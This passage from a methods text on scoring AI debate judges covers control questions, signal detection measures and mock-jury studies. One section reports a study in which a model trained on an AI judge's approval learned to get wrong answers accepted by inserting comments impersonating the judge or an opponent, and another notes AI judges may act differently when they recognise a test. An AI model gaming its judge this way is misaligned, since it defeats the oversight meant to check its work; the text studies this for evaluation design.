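These low numbers may understate the reviewers' ability. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, the first report on the trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) note that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. A judge asked to list everything wrong with an argument could do the same. Asking about each claim separately avoids the problem, though it also shows the judge where to look.

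### Difficulty and matched sets

Control questions need to be hard enough that a damaged judge will miss some, and easy enough that an undamaged judge does clearly better than guessing. In the model with two advocates whose pushes cancel, their noise lowers accuracy from 85% to 73% on moderately hard questions. The drop is smaller on harder questions, from 60% to 56% where guessing would give 50%, and on easier ones, from 99.9% to 96%. A starting accuracy of about 85% leaves room to measure a large fall or a smaller improvement.

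Questions can also become too easy over time. In Buser and colleagues' data, average scores rose over the four years, and the number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 went from 93 to 189. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the images, especially the easy ones, when the average score approaches 90%.

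An experimenter who tests judges before and after a debate needs two sets of questions, because judges may remember their first answers. Two sets that look alike can differ in difficulty. The *BMJ* reviewers who received no training found an average of about 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.13 in the second and 2.71 in the third. Dropout doesn't explain the dip, because the reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed. The second paper's errors were probably harder to find. If those reviewers had sat through a debate between the first two papers, an experimenter might have blamed the debate for the drop.

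Practice can also raise scores. In *XRIndex*, the accuracy of 249 people on an X-ray task rose from 74% in the first block to 79% in the second. If judges scored 74% both before and after a debate, while judges who heard no debate improved from 74% to 79%, the debate would have lowered the first group's final score by five points, even though neither group's score fell.

To build matched sets, the experimenter first tries the questions on judges who won't take part in the main experiment, then pairs questions of the same kind and similar difficulty and puts one from each pair in each set. Half the judges answer set 1 before the debate and set 2 afterwards, and the other half answer them in the opposite order. Another group answers both sets without hearing a debate, so that the experimenter can measure the effect of practice. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching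 tool for residents*, a trial that trained young doctors to review papers, used a simpler kind of matching, in which the first and last of five manuscripts both described randomised trials so that the researchers could compare the reviews.

### Disguise, placement and the judge's care

Judges who recognise a control question may treat it differently from ordinary questions. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images in which the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. This suggests that control questions in a debate experiment should match the ordinary ones in format, length and style, and that people outside the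 experiment should try to pick out the controls. If they do better than chance, the questions need rewriting.

Judges may also recognise the source. The *BMJ* trial used published papers with the authors' names removed and the titles changed, but some reviewers found the originals. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had inserted errors and looked harder. The trial for young doctors used papers from 2004 to 2007, which its participants were unlikely to have read.

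Even a perfectly disguised control question doesn't make an experiment feel like real work. The *BMJ* reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more or less careful. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that people who know they are taking part in research don't face the same stakes, and cite evidence from medical imaging that they perform differently.

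A question's position within a session can also affect the answer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of over a million women in routine screening. The experts called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, while the share of cancers they detected didn't change. A judge might likewise answer a control question about a false claim differently at the end of a long session, regardless of what the advocates did, so the controls should come at the same points in every condition.

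The share of false claims should also be the same in every condition. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, an experiment with airport screeners, how often threats appeared affected how willing screeners were to flag a bag. Adding many false claims to catch careless judges may similarly make judges more suspicious of everything.

Control questions may even undo the harm they are meant to detect. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, Hauser and Schwarz argue that a trick attention check teaches people to expect more tricks, so they think more carefully about later questions that look tricky. But the effect has limits. In *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) found that such checks didn't stop a survey question's context from influencing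 answers.

The safest order is therefore for judges to give their verdict on the debate before they answer any control questions. The same-field and unrelated questions can follow in random order. Comprehension questions should come last, because they remind judges of the debate. However, a short-lived effect may fade before judges reach the later questions. If judges also answer a set of questions before the debate, the experimenter can have a randomly chosen part of each group skip that set. If the judges who skip it give less accurate verdicts than the others, the early questions probably made judges more careful.

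### Control questions for AI judges

An AI judge that saw a question and its answer during training may recall the answer and keep scoring well even when its reasoning has got worse. Writing new questions or changing the names, numbers and correct answers in old ones reduces this risk.

A right answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning, even when the question is new. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), describe AI models that reached correct answers to mathematics problems through steps that made no sense. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems released in the previous few months, and the models did the same on those. An experimenter who scores only final answers could therefore miss a loss in reasoning.

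One remedy is to ask for something the experimenter can check, such as a case in which an argument fails. Elasky and colleagues give an example from a programming task about trees, which are networks that branch out from a single point. The program had to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches, or report that no such tree exists. A tree with three points has a total of at least five, but the program treated a total of three as possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through the case with three points and rejected the program. Asking for a failing case tests whether the judge checks cases beyond the examples it receives.

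AI judges may also recognise that a question is a test and take more care over it than they would in normal use. Fresh wording makes this less likely, because questions in the style of a well-known benchmark are easy to recognise. The experimenter can also give a separate copy of the model a mixture of control and ordinary questions and ask which are tests. If the copy can tell, the judge may be able to as well, but if it can't, that is only weak evidence that the judge treats both kinds alike.

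Instructions can change how an AI judge answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the original instructions told the judge to work through an example and to treat the author's defence as biased. Removing these and two similar instructions raised one judge's score by 8.5 points when it saw a program without any arguments, but lowered another model's score by 6.9 points. A control question that warns of a possible trick might have equally unpredictable effects, so the wording should be neutral and identical across conditions.

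With an AI judge, the experimenter can copy the conversation at the end of the debate and ask one control question in each copy. No control question can then affect the verdict or the answer to another, which is impossible with human judges.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose judges get 85% of control questions right after a plain debate, and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 75% after a manipulated one. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of that size), the number of independent answers needed in each group is

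$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. Here this gives $7.84 \times (0.1275 + 0.1875)/0.01$, or about 250. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% would take about 900.

Some judges are better than others, so answers from the same judge aren't independent, and the formula for repeated AI verdicts applies here too. If 250 judges per group would be enough with one question each, then with five questions each and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 1.4 times as many answers, or about 350, from 70 judges. With twenty questions each, a group needs about 36 judges and more than 700 answers. Each group needs at least about 25 judges, however many questions each one answers.

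These numbers apply to each kind of control question separately, since a total score could hide a loss on one kind if results on the others stay steady. Neither-right debates take the most resources, because the judge must hear a whole debate for each verdict.

Mistakes in the answer key increase the number of answers a study needs. If the key is wrong for a random 10% of true-or-false questions, judges who are really 85% accurate will appear to score 78%, and those who are 75% accurate will appear to score 70%. The difference shrinks from ten points to eight, and the number of independent answers needed in each group to detect it rises from about 250 to about 470.

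## Scoring sensitivity apart from response bias

Accuracy on control questions falls when a judge can't tell true claims from false ones, and also when the judge can tell them apart but is too ready to call claims true. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, scores these two problems separately.

### Two scores from four counts

Suppose a judge rules on 100 true claims and 100 false ones. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of true claims that the judge calls true, and the false alarm rate, $FA$, is the share of false claims that the judge calls true.

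The theory assumes that each claim leaves the judge with an impression of how true it seems. Impressions of true claims and of false claims each follow a normal distribution, with the same spread but different averages. The judge says "true" whenever the impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the spread. Response bias (c) is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the threshold. The formulas are

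$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)],$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share $p$ below it. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) = 0.99$ and $z(0.16) = -0.99$. If 84% of true claims land above the threshold, their average must be 0.99 above it. If 16% of false claims do, their average must be 0.99 below it. The averages are therefore 1.98 apart, or 1.99 before rounding, and the threshold is halfway between them.

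| Judge | Hits | False alarms | Verdicts of "true" | Correct verdicts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84 | 16 | 100 | 168 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Degraded | 69 | 31 | 100 | 138 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Leaning | 93 | 31 | 124 | 162 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Degraded and leaning | 77 | 40 | 117 | 137 | 0.99 | −0.24 |

The degraded judge still calls 50% of claims true, but its d' has halved, as it would if the noise in the judge's impressions had doubled. The leaning judge makes more mistakes than the baseline judge, but its d' is almost unchanged, and the small drop comes from rounding the counts. A negative c means the judge is biased toward saying "true".

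Noise makes a lean look smaller in c, just as it does in a count of wins. Both c and d' are measured in units of the spread of the judge's impressions. The judge in the last row has the same push towards "true" as the leaning judge but twice the noise, so its c is half as large. Dividing c by d' corrects for this and gives about −0.25 for both judges.

AI models can have nearly the same accuracy while making opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on cases that needed the tool and its accuracy on cases that didn't. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

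With $N$ independent claims of each kind, the standard error of d' is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{N\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{FA(1-FA)}{N\,\varphi(z(FA))^2}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve at that point. This is 0.21 for the baseline judge. The difference of 1.0 between the baseline and degraded judges has a standard error of 0.28, so 100 claims of each kind are enough to detect a halving of d'. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of a quarter, an experimenter would need about 260 answers of each kind in each condition.

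The formulas fail when a judge gets every true claim right or never raises a false alarm, because $z(1)$ and $z(0)$ are infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which replaces the hit rate with

$$\frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{N + 1}$$

and treats false alarms in the same way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it to score how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, a judge who makes no mistakes gets a d' of 3.19 on eight claims of each kind and 5.16 on 100. The experimenter should therefore ask the same number of questions in every condition, and apply the correction to every judge. That study also let people answer "not sure" and left those answers out of the scores. If judges can abstain, the experimenter should report how often they did, since d' then describes only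 the claims they ruled on.

### Verdicts between two advocates

In a debate the judge picks A or B instead of saying "true" or "false". The same formulas work if $H$ is the share of verdicts for A when A is right, and $FA$ is the share of verdicts for A when B is right. A negative c then means the judge leans towards A. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of c and leaves d' unchanged. The experimenter can repeat the calculation with "first speaker" in place of A to measure the judge's preference for whoever speaks first.

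For the detective-story debates run by Liu and colleagues, this second calculation gives a d' of 0.22 and a c of −0.56 without manipulation, and 0.08 and −0.21 with it. Both scores moved about two-thirds of the way to zero, as they would if manipulation had added noise. But d' in the debates without manipulation has a standard error of at least 0.3, so we can't tell whether sensitivity fell.

Scores from debates aren't directly comparable with scores from single claims. If a judge forms a separate impression of each answer, with independent noise, the difference between the two impressions has twice the variance. The average difference is $+d'$ when A is right and $-d'$ when B is right, a gap of $2d'$. Dividing that gap by the new spread, $\sqrt{2}$, gives

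$$z(H) - z(FA) = \sqrt{2}\,d'.$$

A judge with no lean who is right in 84% of debates therefore has a d' of about 1.41 for single answers, compared with 1.99 for a judge who judges 84% of single claims correctly. The conversion depends on independent noise, which is doubtful when two advocates argue over the same evidence.

Conversions between formats can fail badly. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the sensitivity of three small language models on trivia questions, once from multiple-choice answers and once from the probability each model gave to an answer it had written itself. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a d' of 3.31 by the multiple-choice method and 1.39 by the other. Part of the gap may come from the multiple-choice questions being too easy, since the model got 97.5% of them right. Comparisons of d' are safest when limited to conditions in which the judge gives the same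 kind of verdict.

### When a judge catches every error

A d' based on a perfect hit rate can hide a large loss. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that check other models' work, five judges reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, in which case the judge could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had checked them. In the most elaborate accounts, the assistant claimed to have verified the very requirement that a flawed recommendation broke.

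In this study a hit means rejecting a flawed recommendation and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one, so a negative c indicates a readiness to reject. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses the opposite convention, in which a lower c means a greater readiness to accept.

Across 4,551 judgments, longer accounts didn't make the judges miss errors. The judges rejected 99.3% of flawed recommendations with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most affected judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, rose from 58% to 96%. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts made some judges more suspicious without making them less able to tell correct recommendations from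 flawed ones. With all five judges pooled, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d', which measures sensitivity, rose from 2.42 to 2.68.

The rise in d' depends on very few verdicts. The published rates imply about four missed errors out of 285 with no account and none with the most elaborate account. After the log-linear correction, going from four misses to none raises $z(H)$ from 2.15 to 2.92, which more than offsets the extra false alarms. If both conditions had four misses, d' would have fallen to about 1.9.

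For Qwen3-Next-80B alone, the reported false alarms and values of c imply that d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. The model rejected all 57 flawed recommendations in each condition, so the corrected $z(H)$ is 2.38 both times and the whole drop comes from the false alarms. But this estimate isn't reliable either. To keep d' at 2.2 with 96% false alarms, the model would have to miss only about one flawed recommendation in 20,000, and 57 trials are too few to rule that out. They are also consistent with a true hit rate of 95%, which would put d' at about zero.

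The judges' explanations are the best evidence that they could still recognise errors. When they rejected a flawed recommendation, they named the requirement it broke 98% of the time. Without restaurant names, about 60% of the reasons for wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation were that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With the most elaborate account, adding the names cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. Greater suspicion is therefore a plausible explanation, but d' can't confirm it at this ceiling. A version with errors that the judges sometimes missed would be a better test.

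The same problem arises with any extreme response bias. A judge who always picks the first speaker gets a d' of zero, whether or not they can tell who is right. To find out whether they can, the experimenter needs data beyond the verdict, such as the judge's confidence.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Some studies of AI judges combine the four counts into one number. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Such training can teach a model to fool the judge instead of solving the problem. In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge ruled.

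Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted. It began inserting comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge's ability to sort right answers from wrong ones declined steadily, whereas in debate it stayed stable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained with the correct answers.

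Kenton and colleagues scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). In terms of hit and false-alarm rates, it is

$$\text{MCC} = (H - FA)\,\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

$H$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $FA$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, $r$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $a$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) explains that the coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no correlation.

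Both kinds of error lower the coefficient, since rejecting right answers lowers $H$ and accepting wrong ones raises $FA$. This matters because both players can exploit the judge, the solver by getting a wrong answer accepted and the critic by getting a right one rejected. In early trials with no limit on critique length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues kept the two sides balanced by limiting critiques to 150 words.

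The coefficient doesn't separate sensitivity from bias, however. It falls from 0.68 for the baseline judge in the table above to 0.38 for the degraded judge, but it also falls to 0.64 for the leaning judge, whose d' has hardly changed. A stronger lean can lower the coefficient as much as degradation does. With 100 claims of each kind, a judge with 98 hits and 50 false alarms has a coefficient of 0.55 and a d' of 2.05, while one with 77 hits and 23 false alarms has a coefficient of 0.54 and a d' of 1.48. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also found that the coefficient varies with the decision threshold.

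The coefficient also depends on the share of claims that are true. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calculated several measures for thousands of combinations of error rates and case mixes, and found that the coefficient is lower when one kind of case is much more common than the other. For the baseline judge, it would drop from 0.68 to 0.49 if 90% of the claims were true.

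The change in the share of right answers probably doesn't explain the advantage of debate in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. If the baseline judge's error rates stayed fixed while that share rose from 65% to 75%, the coefficient would fall only from 0.66 to 0.63. Since the solver stayed more accurate with debate, this would have slightly lowered debate's score. A change in response bias is harder to rule out. Without a critic, the judge accepted more answers while fewer were right, so it could have become less sensitive, more willing to accept answers, or both. With the four counts at each stage of training, readers could calculate d' and c.

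The researchers kept the judge frozen throughout training, so exposure to the answers could not have done it lasting harm. The falling coefficient shows only that the judge did worse on the answers it was given.

### Judges who lean in different directions

Pooling the verdicts of several judges can give a d' lower than that of any individual judge. For example, suppose two judges each have a d' of 2. One leans towards "true" (c = −1), with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The other leans equally far towards "false" (c = +1), with 50% hits and 2% false alarms. Their pooled rates are 74% hits and 26% false alarms, which give a d' of 1.28.

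Pooling judges' responses to compute a single d' could easily produce a false finding of harm. If a debate pushed half the judges towards "true" and half towards "false", the pooled d' would fall even though every judge could still tell true claims from false ones as well as before.

The same thing can happen within a single judge. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, asked Democrats and Republicans to judge true and false political statements, some favouring each party. They measured myside bias as a lower threshold for accepting statements that fit a person's own views, and found that this bias accounted for considerable variation in who accepted false statements. A person with a c of −1 for friendly statements and +1 for unfriendly ones would get the same misleading d' of 1.28 if the experimenter pooled the two kinds. Scoring them separately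 avoids the problem.

To avoid pooling judges, an experimenter can calculate d' for each one and then average. With few questions per judge, though, these scores are noisy and depend heavily on the correction for perfect rates. A regression can estimate them together instead:

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ says "true"}) = \Phi(-c_j + d'_j\,t),$$

where $t$ is +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one. Each judge has their own $c_j$ and $d'_j$, and the model assumes that both vary around a group average, so it relies less on extreme scores from judges with few answers. Adding the experimental condition to the model shows separately how far manipulation moved the average lean and the average sensitivity.

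### When impressions vary by different amounts

The formulas for d' and c assume that impressions of true claims vary as much as impressions of false ones. If they don't, a change in response bias alone can change d'. Suppose impressions of false claims have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of true claims have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67. If the judge says "true" whenever an impression is above a threshold of 1, they have 73% hits and 16% false alarms, and d' is 1.6. Lowering the threshold to 0 gives 88% hits and 50% false alarms, and d' drops to 1.2, which looks like a loss of a quarter of the judge's sensitivity even though only the threshold has changed.

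A different measure, $d_a$, allows for this:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[z(H) - s\,z(FA)],$$

where $s$ is the spread for false claims divided by the spread for true ones. In the example $s$ is 0.6, and $d_a$ is about 1.46 at both thresholds. (Cacioli's paper prints the formula with $s$ multiplying $z(H)$, which is correct only if $s$ is the ratio the other way up.)

Cacioli tested three models on trivia questions at seven temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), across 168,000 trials. In all 42 conditions, the probability a model gave to its own answer had a wider spread for right answers than for wrong ones, with estimates of $s$ mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. These estimates describe how models rate their own answers, so they may not apply to a judge ruling on someone else's arguments.

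The experimenter can't estimate $s$ from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and needs either confidence ratings or verdicts from the same judge at several thresholds. This is less of a problem in debates between two advocates. If the experimenter randomly assigns the true answer to A or B, the judge's impressions when A is right should mirror those when B is right, so the two spreads should be equal unless the label A or B affects how the judge weighs the arguments.

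### Does changing the lean leave sensitivity alone?

If d' and c are separate, something that only makes a judge more inclined to give one answer should change c but not d'. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on open-weight language models that judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The instructions sometimes stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should make a model more inclined to answer "AI" without helping it tell the texts apart.

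The models mostly behaved that way. Across 72 comparisons, c moved by 1.19 on average, and every movement was towards "AI". In 24 comparisons it didn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Sensitivity (d') changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. Swapping the order in which the question named the two answers moved c by 0.78 and d' by 0.16.

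A small fall in d' after a debate, such as 0.15, could therefore be a side effect of a changed lean or of different wording. A fall of 1.0, as in the degraded judge above, would be hard to explain this way. An experimenter could estimate how much d' changes without damage to the judge's reasoning by adding a condition that tells judges only that most of the claims are true.

Laubrock's scores also show that d' can be negative. After it was trained as an assistant, Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper articles because it tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A lean toward one answer can't cause this, since it shifts the ratings of all texts the same way. If a debate leads judges to treat signs of truth as signs of falsehood, d' will fall below zero, and an experimenter who ignored the minus sign would mistake the harm for skill.

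Dong and colleagues shifted response bias by changing the models themselves. They asked models whether it would be wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They made copies of four models more likely to say yes by altering their internal activity, then trained the originals to imitate the copies. Response bias shifted in all four models, but sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of them. For two of the models, the data were precise enough to rule out a change in sensitivity of more than 0.12 on the study's scale. Accuracy rose on tests where a model had started out too cautious, and usually fell where it had started out too willing to act.

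Other ways of shifting a lean can affect sensitivity too. Cacioli expected temperature to change only how cautious a model was, but it changed both scores, partly because a model writes different answers at different temperatures. Instructions to be cautious barely changed c but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. An experimenter who adds "be careful" to only one group's instructions might mistake the drop in sensitivity for damage done by the advocates.

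A lean can also be a preference for a word. Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing their questions, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant going ahead. A model that is reluctant to act makes the same decisions under both wordings, while a model that prefers the word "no" holds back under the original wording and goes ahead under the reversed one. Four of the 16 models tested mainly preferred the word, and the other 12 were still cautious after this preference was accounted for. In a debate experiment, asking some judges which advocate is right and others which is wrong would separate a preference for the label A from a lean towards A's side.

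People's d' can also stay steady under a manipulation that researchers expect to harm their judgement. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) asked 634 people, mostly Chilean university students, to judge true and false headlines about COVID-19. For half the headlines, participants had to keep a five-digit number in mind while deciding. This slowed them down, and they remembered fewer digits, but d' was 2.76 with the extra load and 2.78 without. Response bias, measured by c, barely changed either (0.05 and 0.07), so the study doesn't test whether d' stays the same when response bias shifts.

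With so many people, the result rules out an average fall in d' of more than about 0.1 on these headlines. But the headlines were easy. People called only about 9% of the false ones true, and Puebla and colleagues warn that the task may have taken too little effort for the load to matter. Each person saw only eight true and eight false headlines in each condition, so individual scores were also unreliable. Even with both conditions combined, d' from the odd-numbered headlines correlated only 0.40 with d' from the even-numbered ones, and the figure for c was 0.21. Scores this noisy can show the average change in a large group, but not which people's judgement got worse.

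## Testing whether the judge still tells strong arguments from weak ones

Sensitivity scores need an answer key, and many moral questions don't have one. But people who disagree about a moral question can often agree that one argument is better than another. An experimenter can use that agreement to choose a strong and a weak argument for the same position, then present each to different judges. If a debate has damaged the judges' reasoning, their verdicts should depend less on which argument they heard.

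Suppose the question is whether hospitals should pay people who donate a kidney. In the strong version of the argument, an advocate for payment says that when one region began paying donors, its waiting list fell by 30%, while the list in a neighbouring region that didn't pay stayed the same. In the weak version, the neighbouring list also fell by 30%. Someone who thinks payment is wrong in principle can still see that the weak version gives no reason to believe payment shortened the list.

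The score is the gap in agreement between the two versions:

$$R = A_{\text{strong}} - A_{\text{weak}},$$

where $A_{\text{strong}}$ is the average agreement with the advocate's position among judges who heard the strong version, and $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the average among those who heard the weak one. Degradation shows up as a smaller $R$ after a manipulated debate than after a plain one. The average of the two numbers measures something else, which is how far judges favour the position whatever the quality of the argument for it.

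### An experiment in which the gap closed

*Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) found that the gap in agreement between strong and weak arguments can disappear while average agreement hardly changes. In the first experiment, students listened to a strong or a weak message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The more often the X flashed, the more distracting the task was.

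| Distraction | Agreement, weak message | Agreement, strong message | Gap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.84 | 0.66 | 1.50 | −0.09 |
| Low | −0.46 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Medium | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| High | 0.23 | −0.11 | −0.34 | 0.06 |

With no distraction, students agreed much more with the strong message than with the weak one. With high distraction, they agreed slightly more with the weak one. Petty and colleagues explained that distraction interrupted the thinking that otherwise produced objections to the weak message and supporting thoughts about the strong one. Agreement averaged across the two messages showed no clear trend.

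The groups were small, so the means are imprecise. If each group had 16 students and agreement had a standard deviation of 1, each gap would have a standard error of about 0.35. The fall from 1.50 to −0.34 would still be 3.7 times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. The final −0.34 would be within one standard error of zero, so it isn't good evidence that distracted students preferred the weak message.

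The experiment also used only one pair of messages on one topic, so the result could depend on some other difference between the two, such as how vivid they were. A larger sample of students wouldn't fix this, because an experimenter needs many pairs of messages, just as a test of accuracy needs many questions. And the students faced a distracting task rather than a pair of advocates, so the experiment shows only that this kind of damage is possible.

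### Using the score in a debate

The experimenter can give A the better argument in half the debates and B in the other half. $R$ is then the share of verdicts for A when A has the better argument, minus the share for A when B has it. If the noisy judge from the model of cancelling advocates followed argument quality the same way it followed the truth, the two shares would go from 84% and 16% to 72% and 28%. $R$ would fall from 68 points to 44, even though A would still win half the debates.

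A lean towards one side can also shrink $R$. A judge who picks A in 98% of the debates where A has the better argument, and in 50% of those where B does, has an $R$ of only 48 points, but tells the two kinds of debate apart about as well as the judge whose $R$ is 68. The experimenter can separate the lean from this ability by calculating d' and c, with "A has the better argument" in place of "A is right". Debates in which both arguments are strong, or both are weak, also help to measure the lean, because neither side has the better argument.

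Lawyers can lean heavily toward one answer. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera describes asking attorneys whether they would try to keep an opposing expert's research out of a trial. Some read about a sound study and others about a flawed one. The quality made no difference, and 95% said they would try. With so many giving the same answer, there was little room for the groups to differ, so this result alone doesn't show that the attorneys missed the flaws. The questions they planned to ask the expert are better evidence that they did, because they challenged the soundness of the good study as often as that of the flawed ones.

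A single argument may have only a weak effect on moral verdicts, so it can take many verdicts to detect a loss in the judge's ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones. If the share of verdicts for the better argument falls from 84% to 72%, an 80% chance of detecting the fall requires about 180 independent verdicts in each condition. A fall from 60% to 55% requires about 1,500.

### When judges doubt both sides

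Judges who become more suspicious of everyone don't necessarily get better at spotting bad arguments. The invented figures below show the share of jurors who accept an expert's conclusion when the expert's study is sound and when it is flawed.

| State of the jurors | Sound study | Flawed study | Gap in points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the other side speaks | 60% | 50% | 10 | 55% |
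| More alert to flaws | 60% | 30% | 30 | 45% |
| More sceptical of everything | 45% | 35% | 10 | 40% |
| Less able to tell the difference | 55% | 55% | 0 | 55% |

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a ruling about when courts should admit scientific evidence, the US Supreme Court reasoned that if bad science reached a jury, safeguards such as contrary testimony would limit the damage. The Court hoped these safeguards would make jurors more alert.

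Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this with mock jurors who read the transcript of a child sexual abuse trial. A defence expert testified about how suggestible child witnesses are, using research that was sound in some versions and flawed in others. The prosecution called no expert, one who ignored the quality of that research, or one who addressed its methods.

An opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony instead of alert to flaws in the defence's research. Jurors also convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods and whether or not the defence's research was sound. So the harm favoured the prosecution. General scepticism about experts can help one side, and here the defence had more to lose from it because its expert was the only one to testify when the prosecution had none.

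The experiment isn't clear evidence of degradation either. Jurors who heard no opposing expert rated the sound and flawed research about equally, so they had little ability to tell the two apart in the first place. Jurors who heard the research's methods criticised did rate the flawed research lower, but the difference was only marginally significant.

In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera traces the scepticism to two mental shortcuts. Jurors assume that experts are "hired guns" who support whoever pays them, and that if two experts disagree, scientists in general must be divided. Both shortcuts are reactions to the disagreement itself, so a judge can use them without following either argument. The same could happen in a debate between AI advocates, where the judge knows that each has to defend its side.

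Other safeguards have had mixed results, according to Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science. Opposing experts did make jurors more alert when the experts used a visual demonstration to go through a study's flaws and explain why they undermined its conclusions. Cross-examination helped jurors recognise that a study had no control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable or that a study didn't measure what it was meant to. An experimenter who plants only one kind of flaw could therefore miss a loss in the judge's ability to spot another kind.

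*Individual versus group decision making*, another mock-jury experiment, defined a scientifically accurate verdict as one that agrees with the expert whose study is better. Experimenters can therefore judge a verdict even when nobody knows whether the defendant is guilty. Cross-examination that pointed out the weaker study's flaws made jurors' verdicts depend more on the quality of the experts' studies, partly because it made deliberation more productive. Some earlier experiments may have found no benefit because their jurors never deliberated.

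### Two conflicting comments and a full count of opinion

Two opposing comments can make people less responsive to good evidence they already have. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016), participants saw how many critics had given each film positive, mixed or negative reviews, then estimated its overall score on a review website from 0 to 100. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided about the other five. One group saw only the counts, while another also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

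In all three versions of the experiment, people who saw excerpts as well as counts distinguished less clearly between the two kinds of film in their ratings than people who saw only the counts. The excerpts should hardly have mattered, because the counts already covered every critic. The differences between the groups were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest came from the version in which participants had to rate each excerpt, which ensured that they read it.

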